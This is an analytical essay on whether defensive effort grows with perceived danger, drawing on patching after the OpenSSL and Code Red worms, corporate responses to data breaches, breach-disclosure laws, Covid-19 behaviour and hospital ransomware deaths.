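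These elasticities need some caution because they compare repairs with the number of flaws, not with the harm people perceive. If Qualys gained customers, its records would contain more flaws and more repairs, which would push the elasticity towards 1 even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Abbasi's conclusion that manual patching has reached its limit and that companies need automated repair may be right, but Qualys has a commercial interest in it because it sells tools for managing flaws.

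Repairs made before a flaw reached the list grew more slowly, rising by 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025, to 64 million. The number of flaws rose by 78 per cent, which gives an elasticity of about 0.45. Only 12 per cent of the repairs organisations needed to make came before CISA confirmed an attack. This looks like the Slapper pattern on a much larger scale, with most defenders waiting for proof. But attackers have also become faster, and if CISA lists a flaw within days of its discovery, even a diligent organisation has little time to repair it before it is listed.

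None of this shows that the list itself speeds up repair. A flaw that attackers are using also gets news coverage and urgent notices from the software's maker, so organisations might have fixed it just as quickly without CISA. The best test would compare listed flaws with otherwise similar ones that CISA left out. The repair rate improved for two years running, as one would expect if the list were helping, but then fell while the list was still in force. Verizon blames the fall on the growing number of flaws, and Help Net Security notes that Verizon's data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for them.

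In October 2026 the credit rating company Moody's reported that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). That is about twice Verizon's median of 43 days, while Qualys reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. These figures probably differ because they use different samples and definitions, so the Moody's result isn't evidence that patching has slowed since Verizon's study.

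Severity alone seems to be a weak motive for patching. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) examines flaws that score at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. Software makers and researchers had been publishing such flaws more quickly, but faster publication didn't reliably lead to faster repair. The median repair time was 1,668 days, which is so far from the other medians that it must measure something different. Repair was faster in regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications, presumably because regulators gave organisations a reason to act.

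A warning with no authority behind it may achieve little. In *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), researchers scanned 129 organisations in March 2026 and then emailed a report to 43 of them. Eight months later, they detected no difference in repair between the organisations that had received a report and those that hadn't. They could recheck only 79 serious problems across the two groups, so they might have missed a modest effect.

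The US government has since tied its deadlines more closely to how dangerous a flaw is. In June 2026 CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to put off lower-risk ones. The deadline depends on four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. CyberScoop reports that if a flaw meets all four, an agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is requiring its suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December.

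This is close to what Bob expects. Officials saw that attacks were getting faster, partly because of AI, and cut the tightest deadline from two or three weeks to three days. But agencies had 180 days, until early December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines, so there is no record yet of whether they can.

### Attackers also respond to severity

Defenders and attackers both have reason to act quickly on a flaw that gives an attacker full control of a popular program. The security company Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The headline figure in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) also comes from Rapid7's data.

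Defenders may work faster against a more severe worm, as the directional claim predicts, and still suffer more damage. On Rescorla's curve, 86 per cent of the servers would have been vulnerable to a worm that arrived three days after the announcement, compared with 60 per cent on day 45. If alarmed administrators had patched twice as fast, about 79 per cent would still have been vulnerable to the early worm.

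*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) finds the same shift over a longer period. It examined 1,632 exploited flaws, nearly all of them from CISA's list, and grouped them by year of publication. The share that attackers had used by the day of publication rose from almost nothing to at least 30 per cent, and the share used within a week rose further. Part of this trend is an illusion, because the list began in 2021 and older flaws could get onto it only years after publication, which makes early attackers look slower than they were. But the time available to defenders had still shrunk to days when the researchers left out the affected years. The data cover only exploited flaws, so they can't show how likely a new flaw is to be attacked.

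### Why some machines stay open

People who delay a patch may still take the danger seriously. The first OpenSSL fix contained a mistake that let an attacker crash the server. The developers rushed out a second version, which some users couldn't install properly, and then a third. Administrators who had acted on the first day needed to update again, and most didn't bother. Those who waited until Slapper appeared went straight to the third version and interrupted their service only once. They got the better fix for less work, provided nobody had broken in while they waited.

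Most of the early patchers skipped the second update, which is also weak evidence that defensive investment rises with perceived lethality. The remaining fault was less dangerous because it could crash a server but not give an attacker control of it, and fewer than 5 per cent of the servers had the third version four weeks after the original announcement. But this fault also got less publicity, and not every supplier released a fix for it.

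Patching rates also depend on how hard it is to patch. Among servers running the latest version of OpenSSL when the flaw became public, administrators fixed 70 per cent within four weeks. They fixed 30 to 40 per cent of those slightly out of date, fewer than 10 per cent of most older ones and none of the oldest. An administrator who has skipped several years of updates may also have to replace other programs before the new version will work. Administrators patch the easy machines first, so by the time a worm arrives, the remaining ones are mostly those that are hard to fix or that nobody looks after. A weak response at that stage could reflect the difficulty of patching as much as a lack of fear.

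This also makes old flaws look more typical than they are. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from 1,293 companies in which 86 to 97 per cent of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. If a company found 100 flaws a month, fixed 90 of them after a week and never fixed the other ten, about 87 per cent of its open flaws would be more than 90 days old after three years. The leftover flaws are still dangerous, since a worm needs only one way in. The servers that stayed vulnerable in Rescorla's sample included some at universities, government agencies and well-known internet providers, not just those hosting abandoned websites.

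### When one organisation patches for many

Some of the fastest patching in 2002 came from hosting companies, which run websites for other people. Four weeks after the OpenSSL announcement, 71 per cent of servers were still vulnerable in groups of one to four that appeared to share an operator, compared with 33 per cent in groups of 15 to 30 and 15 per cent among 69 servers at Verio, a large hosting company. Two of the three big jumps in Rescorla's patching curve came from hosting companies updating their machines, first SecureSites and then Verio.

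A company with many similar servers can work out once how to install a patch and then repeat the process with little extra effort, and it has customers who might leave after a break-in. But Donelan warns against mistaking size for good management. Within an organisation, he says, nearly all the computers tend to be patched or nearly all unpatched, so a bad decision also affects many computers. Consistent with this, the hosting company Alabanza fixed none of its servers in the study before Slapper appeared and all of them afterwards.

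Software makers can reach many more machines than a hosting company can. In January 2002, six months after Code Red, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose. The company then halted much of its work on Windows for several weeks while programmers took security training and searched the code for flaws. In 2004 it released a major update to Windows XP that switched on a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections, and urged users to turn on automatic updates.

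Microsoft made this large investment even though it had suffered little of the direct damage from Code Red. The investment came after the harm, as the reactive view predicts, but it continued well after the news coverage faded. Gates's reasons were partly commercial, since he feared that customers wouldn't use software they didn't trust. The own-loss view can also explain the investment if lost sales count as a loss.

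Automatic updates also patch the computers of people who do nothing. In 2001 an office worker who had never heard of Code Red kept a vulnerable computer, but would have received the patch if automatic updates had been switched on. Automatic updates work less well for servers and hospital equipment, where an unexpected restart can be disruptive and staff often prefer to choose when it happens.

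## What organisations do after a data breach

A data breach harms one organisation and the people whose information it held, whereas a worm threatens every computer with the flaw it exploits. Researchers can therefore compare breached organisations with similar ones that escaped. Some extra investment by victims is consistent with all three views of what drives defence. The views differ on whether worse breaches lead to larger responses, whether the investment lasts, and whether organisations that have only heard about a breach also respond.

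### Hiring after a breach

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,435 American organisations that had suffered a breach with 87,628 that had no recorded breach. It tracked online job advertisements for six months before and after each victim's first breach. After a breach, the chance that an organisation advertised at least one cybersecurity job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Victims normally advertised such jobs in about a quarter of months, so the increase was roughly 8 per cent. Most of the increase came in the second three months after the breach, when the effect reached 3.4 points.

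Victims' cybersecurity job advertisements rose by 31 per cent after a breach, from 3.7 a month to 4.9, but their advertisements of all kinds rose by 26 per cent. After comparing victims with other organisations, Bana and colleagues attribute only about 0.4 extra cybersecurity advertisements a month to the breach. Victims were much larger than the other organisations, with about 129 advertisements a month against 11, and large employers may have been expanding their security teams anyway. But the two groups' hiring moved together before the breaches, victims did not advertise more jobs in unrelated fields, and organisations that had lost laptops or paper records did not look for more security staff. These checks make it likely that the breaches caused the increase.

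Job advertisements capture only part of defence, because an organisation can also train its existing staff, buy software or pay an outside firm. Not all of the hiring was defensive. The chance of advertising for lawyers or public relations staff also rose by 2.1 percentage points. Bana and colleagues call these hires symbolic, because they deal with the consequences of a breach rather than its cause. That description is a little unfair to lawyers, who can make an organisation follow security rules, but it fits public relations staff. The team later found that public relations hires often came before the cybersecurity ones. It also estimated that the average victim became willing to spend about $62,000 more a year on wages for cybersecurity, legal and public relations staff combined.

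Bana and colleagues consider the response small for the severity of the attacks, and suspect that victims have too little incentive to do more. But a firm that was already spending roughly what its own losses justified would have little reason to hire many people after a single breach, which could explain the small response without any carelessness. Against the median loss of $603,000 in Cyentia Institute's figures, an extra $62,000 a year would pay for itself only if it cut the yearly chance of an incident by about 10 percentage points, which is more than the average firm's entire chance of having one. Against the mean loss of $14 million, a cut of less than half a point would be enough. Customers might still want more protection than a firm's own losses justify.

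### Security products and boardrooms

In a newer study, *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) examined the security products installed by 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. They matched each organisation to one of similar size in the same industry that had not disclosed an attack, and compared the two groups' products in 2018 and 2022. They also checked how many of five basic functions the products covered: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering.

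| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Core types of product, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| All types of product, out of 12 | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 |
| Number of security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

The groups were almost identical before the attacks, and by 2022 the victims covered about half a function more than the comparison organisations. Nearly half of the victims' progress on this measure would probably have happened without an attack, since the other organisations improved too. The clearest difference is that victims added products of the four core types, which include firewalls and login controls, while the others did not. The difference in the total number of products could be due to chance, but the number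 of functions covered probably matters more, because a second firewall adds less protection than a first alarm system. However, organisations may not use the products they own well, and some of the comparison organisations may have suffered attacks they never disclosed.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), cited by Hajizada and colleagues, found that proactive security investments in health care were more cost-effective than reactive ones and led to fewer later breaches. This seems to conflict with Böhme and Moore's case for waiting to be attacked. Perhaps health care providers already knew where they were weak, so they learned little from an attack. Alternatively, well-managed providers may both invest early and suffer fewer breaches for other reasons.

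Attacks also change what company boards pay attention to. In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) studied 307 attacks on listed American companies between 2005 and 2017 and found that victims strengthened their risk management and information technology. For companies that lost people's financial information, they compared the three years before and after the attack with the same years at similar companies. Victims' boards became 19 percentage points more likely to take explicit responsibility for monitoring risk across the company. However, companies whose boards paid less attention to risk were more likely to be attacked, so the victims had more room to improve. A board can also set up a risk committee cheaply without making the company much safer.

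Some reactions protect only the company. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* finds that companies hold more cash after a breach and cut their overall investment. The cash helps a company survive its next breach but doesn't help the people whose data is stolen.

### Size, publicity and time

None of these studies estimates an elasticity of defence, and there is little evidence on whether worse breaches lead to more investment. When Bana and colleagues used each organisation's largest breach by records exposed instead of its first, their results hardly changed. This is a weak test, because it alters the data only for organisations with more than one breach. Hajizada and colleagues cite research by Shaikh and Siponen (2024) in which costlier breaches led firms to invest more. Kamiya and colleagues describe a large response by the retailer Target, which announced $100 million of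 security upgrades on the day it disclosed its 2013 breach. That was about a third of the breach-related expenses it later reported.

Publicity has a clearer effect. Bana and colleagues divided breaches by how much extra news coverage they brought. After heavily covered breaches, the chance that the breached organisation advertised a cybersecurity job rose by 6.6 percentage points, about three times the average rise across all breaches, with no significant rise in legal and public relations jobs. After less covered breaches, both kinds of hiring rose slightly. Dividing the breaches by Google searches gave similar results.

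News coverage is a poor measure of harm. The correlation between the number of records exposed and the number of news articles was only 0.09 after excluding the 21 breaches that exposed more than a million records each. Organisations therefore seem to respond more to attention than to the number of people affected, which fits the own-loss view. A breach that makes headlines threatens the organisation's business, though it may harm the people whose data was lost no more than an unreported breach would. But journalists don't choose breaches at random, and the heavily covered ones may have involved more sensitive data.

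Companies can also reduce their losses by announcing breaches when other news is likely to draw attention away. Bana and colleagues cite Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), who found that companies time their announcements for busy news days. For the median company, unusually heavy news on the day reduced the fall in market value from $347 million to $85 million. A company that can limit its losses this way has less reason to spend money on security.

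There is no sign that the response fades quickly. Bana and colleagues stopped counting after six months, when the effect was still growing. Hajizada and colleagues found broader protection two to three years after the attacks. In Kamiya and colleagues' data, the increase in board attention was 16 percentage points in the year of the attack, 17 the next year and 29 the year after. Unlike a flood insurance policy, a committee or an installed product stays in place until somebody removes it. But the increase in flood insurance that Gallagher found took nine years to disappear, and none of the breach studies covers nearly that long.

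### Disclosure laws

Many breaches made the news only because companies had to disclose them. In September 2002 California became the first American state to require companies to tell people when someone had gained unauthorised access to their personal data. By 2018 all fifty states had such a law (Kesari, 2023, *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*). Lawmakers wanted people to be able to protect themselves after a breach. They also hoped that embarrassment and lost business would turn part of the externality into a private loss and so push companies to invest in security.

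Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, tested whether companies responded to California's disclosure law by updating their web servers. He followed about 14,000 companies inside and outside California in the early 2000s, using data from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages that also records the server software each site reports using. He chose businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, shops and nursing homes, because those in other states had little reason to respond to a Californian law.

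Companies using Apache, then the most popular server software, ran versions that were about 19 months old on average. The law led Californian companies to use versions about ten days newer than they otherwise would have, a change of 1.7 per cent. Different assumptions about sites that hid their version number raise the estimate to as much as 2.7 per cent. The effect was larger for companies with more than 250 employees, whose software was up to 7.9 per cent newer. Users of Microsoft's server software showed no detectable change, but the records for them show only major new versions and would miss most security updates.

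Murciano-Goroff also estimated how the age of a company's software relates to its risk of a publicly reported hack. Even if older software causes all the extra risk, which the data can't establish, the law would reduce the odds of a hack by less than half a per cent on average.

News of a specific danger seems to have had a much larger effect. After a security flaw in Apache was announced, the average age of companies' software dropped sharply in July 2002, both inside and outside California. The drop was so large that Murciano-Goroff used only later months to analyse the law. This supports the claim that defensive investment rises with perceived lethality, since many companies updated their software when they learned of the flaw, before any state required them to disclose breaches.

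Companies also pay attention to the exact terms of a law. Murciano-Goroff cites Miller and Tucker (2011), who found more investment in encryption in states that excused organisations from reporting the loss of encrypted data. Encryption makes stolen data much harder to use, so the cheapest way to avoid an embarrassing announcement also protected customers. More generally, *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* finds that companies were more likely to increase cybersecurity investment after states passed disclosure laws.

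It is harder to tell whether the laws reduced harm. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used US Federal Trade Commission data and found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent on average. Breaches caused at most 35 per cent of the identity thefts whose origin was known. If that share holds for all cases, and the whole decline came from thefts that began with a breach, those thefts fell by at least 17 per cent. That would be a substantial benefit, but some of it may have come from consumers watching their accounts more closely after a warning rather than from better security at companies.

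Studies disagree about whether breach notification laws reduce breaches. Greenwood and Vaaler (2021), whom Bana and colleagues cite, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, while other researchers have found a decline. The effect is hard to measure because a law that prevents some breaches also reveals others that would have gone unreported.

Customers may punish companies less than lawmakers hoped. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no fall in revenue at a retailer after a breach. In a survey that Bana and colleagues cite, only 11 per cent of people stopped dealing with a company after it lost their data. By contrast, Kamiya and colleagues found that sales growth at listed retailers that lost financial information fell by 5.4 percentage points relative to similar companies. Some companies therefore do risk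 losing sales, but the risk is probably too uneven to make all of them take their customers' losses into account.

### Learned and compelled investment

A company may invest in security after a breach because it has changed its beliefs about how likely or costly attacks are, or about which defences work. It may also invest because a court, a regulator or a business partner requires it to. Bob's argument depends mostly on companies investing for the first reason. If they invest only when required to, a dangerous threat leads to defence only where somebody has the power to require it and uses that power.

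Kamiya and colleagues offer a way to detect whether companies learn from an attack. A company that already knew how likely an attack was and how much it would cost would learn nothing new from suffering one, so unless it was short of money, it should repair the damage and return to its old policies. The lasting changes on victims' boards therefore suggest that the companies had underestimated the risk. But Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that an emotional reaction to a rare and unpleasant event could produce the same changes.

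Investors also seem to learn from attacks. Kamiya and colleagues found that companies lost $104 billion in market value across 75 attacks after which their share prices fell. Their known direct costs were about 1 per cent of that. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it excludes attacks after which share prices rose, and direct costs were known for only 21 of the 75. Even for those 21, direct costs explained only about 7 per cent of the loss. Investors may have expected lost customers, more attacks or higher spending on security.

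Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, found that after breaches at their peers, companies that had not been breached went on to have fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts and the systems behind them reliable. This is better evidence for Bob than anything the victims did, because these companies acted before they had been harmed. But another company still had to be breached first, and regulators or auditors may have put pressure on the whole industry afterwards. A company can also report fewer weaknesses because it has looked for them less carefully.

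The Equifax case shows how hard it is to separate learning from compulsion. Equifax, a credit bureau, collects information on people's debts and sells it to lenders. In March 2017 a patch was released for a serious flaw in Struts, a free program Equifax used on its websites. Equifax failed to install the patch on one site, and from May attackers used the flaw to steal the personal information of nearly 148 million people. Most of them were not Equifax's customers and had never chosen to give it their data, so they couldn't punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

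Equifax disclosed the breach on 7 September 2017 and announced the replacement of its chief information officer and chief security officer eight days later. *Learning from Digital Failures?* interprets such changes as an attempt to drop bad routines, but they also let a company show that it has held someone responsible. Kamiya and colleagues note that two months after the announcement, Equifax's share price was almost a quarter lower than before the attack. The company's owners therefore had a strong reason to demand better security and, unlike most of the victims, the power to do so.

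Regulators acted more slowly. In June 2018 eight state banking regulators ordered Equifax's board to improve its oversight of security, including how the company installed patches. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle with the FTC, another federal agency and the states. That is between $4 and $5 for each person affected. A separate settlement of consumers' lawsuits required the company to spend at least $1 billion on security and related technology over five years.

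Before the settlements, Equifax had already begun a $1.25 billion programme of technology and security improvements for 2018 to 2020. This was more than the settlements required, so the required minimum probably added little to its budget. Only some of the programme counts as defence. Part of it moved the company's systems to the cloud, which Equifax also expected to save money.

Equifax had faced lawsuits and investigations since September 2017, and it may have started early because it expected an order to improve its security. The early start therefore doesn't prove that the company acted voluntarily. Any lesson it took from the breach may have been partly about how much courts and regulators could cost it.

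Legal compulsion may have mattered more for how long the improvements last. The FTC's order requires Equifax to maintain a security programme for 20 years, have outsiders assess it every two years, and have the board certify each year that the company is complying. These duties will continue after the executives who were there during the breach have left.

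## Whether deaths change the response

Neither Code Red nor the Equifax breach is known to have killed anyone, so a defender of the proportional claim can say that worms and breaches never tested it. A manager who puts off a patch is usually risking a modest sum of money and may have more urgent problems. The defender can argue that people take threats to their lives far more seriously, so a weak response to a worm is little evidence of how they would respond to something deadly.

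The objection is reasonable, but if worms are too harmless to be evidence against Bob, the rush to patch after Slapper can't be evidence for him either. Someone who responds in proportion to perceived harm should also do so whether the harm is £500 or £5 million, so the objection is a defence of a different claim, that the response jumps once lives are at stake.

Comparing Covid-19 with ransomware attacks on hospitals gives a rough test of that idea. Both killed people, but the danger from Covid-19 was personal and visible to anyone, while the deaths from hospital attacks show up mainly in statistics.

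### Staying at home in 2020

Most American states and counties that ordered residents to stay at home did so in late March or early April 2020. The effect of these orders is hard to measure because the outbreaks that prompted them also frightened the public. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) therefore compared businesses that were under different rules but in the same commuting zone, a group of counties that share a labour market. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never did.

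Goolsbee and Syverson used mobile phone data to count visits to 2.25 million businesses. Between the start of March and the week of 12 April, visits fell by 60 per cent. The orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of that. If the analysis had ignored neighbouring areas, the orders would have appeared to cause a fall of about half.

Lifting the orders had a similarly small effect. Visits fell by 8 per cent when governments imposed the orders and rose by 5 per cent when they ended, and the difference in size could be due to chance. Goolsbee and Syverson later repeated the analysis for the summer of 2020 and the following winter and again found effects of about 8 per cent.

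People also seem to have stayed away to avoid infection, not just to save money. At the lowest point, visits had fallen by more than 70 per cent at the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry and state, but by only about 45 per cent at the quietest fifth.

This is some of the best evidence for Bob's view. Within six weeks, millions of people gave up much of their normal lives, mostly by choice. Visits began to fall before most of the orders took effect, so people recognized that the danger was serious without a government telling them.

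However, the response was much less than proportional to the number of local deaths. Goolsbee and Syverson's main estimate, which compares counties within a commuting zone, implies that ten times as many deaths reduced visits by about 7 per cent. That probably understates the effect of fear, because people in neighbouring counties watch the same news and react to deaths in each other's counties. When the comparison was not restricted to neighbouring areas, ten times as many deaths went with 21 per cent fewer visits, but that figure also includes the effects of national news and anything else that changed as deaths rose.

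These figures give a rough elasticity of defence if we measure defence by the visits people gave up. If people had already given up half of their usual visits before deaths rose tenfold, they would give up 53 to 60 per cent afterwards, an elasticity of 0.03 to 0.08. If they had given up only a tenth beforehand, the elasticity would be 0.2 to 0.46.

People in the first example could not have responded in exact proportion, since nobody can give up five times as many visits as they normally make. The number of visits also understates the sacrifice, because people presumably cancel the trips they care about least first, and each further cut means giving up one they value more. The low elasticity therefore partly reflects how much people had already cut back.

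### What people thought the risk was

Deaths in a county are only a stand-in for perceived lethality. *Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2022) measured beliefs directly in three American surveys between May and December 2020, with 4,525 responses in total. The surveys asked people to imagine 1,000 others very similar to themselves who caught Covid-19, and to estimate how many would die.

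| Age group | Mean estimate of own risk | Median estimate | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 | 8% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Over 69 | 3.6% | 1% | 4.7% |

The older group faced about 470 times the younger group's risk, yet its mean estimate was less than half the younger group's. If both groups had taken precautions in exact proportion to their beliefs, the younger group would have been more than twice as careful as the older one. The claim that precautions are proportional to perceived risk would then have been true, even though the group in more danger would have been less careful.

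The question slightly exaggerates how much young people overestimated their risk. One death in 1,000 was already ten times their actual risk, so anyone who didn't answer zero had to overestimate. But this can't explain a median answer of 20 deaths in 1,000.

Bordalo and colleagues think people judge a new danger partly by recalling past experiences and using them to imagine it. They think older people have more unrelated memories, including many of troubles they survived, which make it harder to imagine a death from Covid-19. The surveys offer some support for this explanation. People who had recently been in hospital for another reason were more pessimistic about Covid-19, as were people who had caught the virus, even when estimating the risk to others.

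Local deaths also made people more pessimistic, but the effect weakened with time since the local peak. The number of infections had no reliable effect. Estimating the chance that an infection is fatal requires both figures, but people seem to have reacted to the deaths without considering how many infections had produced them.

The results complicate the own-loss view of the pandemic. Young people who stayed at home protected their older neighbours far more than themselves, but many probably believed they were in serious danger. They may have been cautious for selfish reasons, and because they overestimated their own risk, while still helping everyone else. If they had known their real risk, they might have gone out more.

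### Caution that rises and falls with deaths

Caution that rises and falls with the death count could hold R, the average number of people each case infects, near 1, as it seems to have done in the United States. In an invented example, R would be 3 if nobody took precautions, and it falls in proportion to the contacts people give up. At 100 deaths a day, people give up half of their contacts, so R is 1.5 and the epidemic grows. At 1,000 they give up three-quarters, which lowers R to 0.75, and the epidemic shrinks. At 300 they give up two-thirds and R is 1, so deaths stay at that level until immunity, a vaccine or a change in behaviour alters R.

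The epidemic doesn't end, because people relax before they have eliminated the virus. If deaths fall to 200 a day, people go out more and infections rise again. In practice, deaths come weeks after infection, so people react and relax late, which produces waves instead of a steady level.

This is better for the sufficiency claim than it may seem. If the virus killed ten times as many of the people it infected, and people responded to deaths in the same way, there would still be 300 deaths a day, from a tenth as many infections, so residual loss would not grow with lethality. It would grow with contagiousness, though. If each case led to four others instead of three, people would have to give up three-quarters of their contacts, which they would do only at 1,000 deaths a day.

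Goolsbee and Syverson found that recent deaths kept people away from businesses in the summer of 2020, which fits this account well. In the autumn and winter, the total number of deaths since the start of the pandemic mattered more, which fits less well.

The orders could still have mattered despite their small effect on visits. If infections fell in proportion to visits, an 8 per cent cut would reduce R from 1.05 to 0.97 and turn slow growth into slow decline. Syverson himself cautioned, according to the business school's magazine, Chicago Booth, that people take voluntary precautions only up to a point. Someone deciding whether to eat in a restaurant has more reason to consider their own risk of infection than the risk to everyone they might go on to infect.

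### Patients in attacked hospitals

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays the attacker. A hospital under attack may lose access to patients' records, scans and test results. In October 2026 a cybersecurity incident led the University of New Mexico's health system to send ambulances elsewhere and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

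Such disruption may not kill people, because some hospital treatment does little good. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay tested this in *Hacked to Pieces?* using records from Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. They identified 74 ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021 that affected 163 hospitals. In the first week of an attack, these hospitals treated 17 to 25 per cent fewer patients.

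To estimate the effect of attacks on deaths, McGlave and colleagues looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, so the attack could not have affected who was admitted. They compared these patients with those the same hospitals had discharged in the previous five weeks. They also made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack, because patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have just left.

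The chance of dying in hospital rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21 per cent, at attacked hospitals relative to other hospitals in the same state. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rise was 1.2 percentage points, or 36 per cent, relative to hospitals that were attacked later. In the 31 most disruptive attacks, it was between 36 and 55 per cent, depending on the comparison group. The increase was larger for Black patients than for patients overall.

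The journal version appeared in February 2026. According to Paubox, an email security company, this version compares attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked later and finds an increase of 34 to 38 per cent.

An earlier working version estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, a figure quoted by the security company ThreatDown. That is less than one death per attack on average. The estimate excludes patients with other insurance, so the true number was probably higher.

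However, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths when they followed patients until 30 days after discharge. Some of the patients who died in hospital may have been close to death anyway, or may have died there rather than after leaving because the attack delayed their discharge. The longer measure might also be too noisy to detect a small effect.

Even if the estimate is right, doctors usually can't tell which patients died because of an attack. Roughly three in 100 Medicare patients die in hospital in normal times and four in 100 during an attack, so about three of those four would have died anyway.

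The few individual cases show the same difficulty. SecureWorld (2024) describes a lawsuit alleging that a hospital's poor care during an attack contributed to a baby's death. The hospital denied responsibility and the case was settled privately, so no court decided what caused the death. In the Synnovis case, the London hospital trust confirmed a link between the attack and a death, but it listed the wait for a blood test as one of several contributing factors.

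### What hospitals and governments did next

An early version of the mortality findings came out in October 2023. Saad Chaudhry, the chief digital officer of a hospital group in Maryland, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that the findings would push hospitals to do more. This was a small-scale version of Bob's prediction that clear evidence of deaths would lead to more defence.

The main American response since then has been the health department's January 2025 proposal to strengthen the security rule under HIPAA, the law that protects health records. Among other things, the proposal would require encryption and stronger password controls. But *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026) says the department was responding to a rise in large data breaches between 2018 and 2023. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that deaths prompted action.

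The proposal then stalled. The law firm Troutman (2026) reports that in December 2025 more than 100 health care organisations asked the department to withdraw it, partly because of the cost of complying. The department had planned to finish the rule by May 2026. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the department has since moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action". LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, explains that agencies use this label for rules they don't expect to act on within 12 months, and that the dates given are usually aspirational.

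A general slowdown in rulemaking doesn't fully explain the delay, because the same department issued a rule in November 2026 to help patients get their health records faster (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). The department's programme of voluntary security guidance for hospitals has also published nothing new since 2024, according to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). The association, which represents companies that make health record software, wants the government to revive the programme, but it also objects that the proposed rule tells hospitals to follow "authoritative sources" without naming any.

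The British government announced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024, the month after the Synnovis attack, and introduced it in Parliament in November 2025. The bill aimed partly to let regulators set security duties for critical suppliers, including companies that run diagnostic tests for the health service, which would close the gap that the attack exposed. The announcement came about a year before anyone publicly confirmed that a patient had died, so the cancelled operations and disruption in London probably did more to prompt the bill than the death did.

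Hospitals rarely publish what they spend on security, so their response is hard to measure. They do have a financial reason to act. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an attack costs the average American hospital about $1.5 million in lost revenue, or 0.66 per cent of its annual revenue, before legal and repair costs. That is a serious loss for an organisation with a profit margin of 2 or 3 per cent. But the loss comes from treating fewer patients, and it would be almost the same if nobody died. McDill (2026) also points out in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* that many rural hospitals and those that serve poor patients have little money to spare.

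Security can also harm patients. Krebs on Security (2019) describes Vanderbilt University research that found suspected heart attack patients waited an extra 2.7 minutes for a heart tracing at hospitals that had suffered a data breach. These hospitals also had up to 36 additional deaths a year for every 10,000 heart attacks. The researchers linked this to the hospitals' efforts to improve security after the breach, though breached hospitals may have differed in other ways. If the link is real, a hospital that hesitates to add another login screen may be weighing one risk to patients against another.

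The Health Management Academy, an industry research group, counted 21 cyberattacks that publicly disrupted care at American hospitals in 2023, 13 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and eight in the first nine months of 2026 (Van Alstin (2026), in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*). The decline may mean that hospitals have become better at keeping attackers out or at working through an attack. But the count doesn't reflect the size of each attack. A single attack in May 2024 took records offline at about 140 hospitals, almost as many as McGlave and colleagues studied over six years.

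The government keeps no equivalent count. Its public database covers breaches of patients' data, so an attack that closes an emergency department without exposing any records need not appear there. Officials had years of figures on stolen records but none on delayed operations, which may help explain why the proposed rule was a response to breaches.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Covid-19 | Ransomware in hospitals |
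|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Daily counts of local deaths | Disruption is public, but most deaths appear only in statistical studies |
| Attribution | Doctors could usually test for the virus | Rarely possible for an individual patient |
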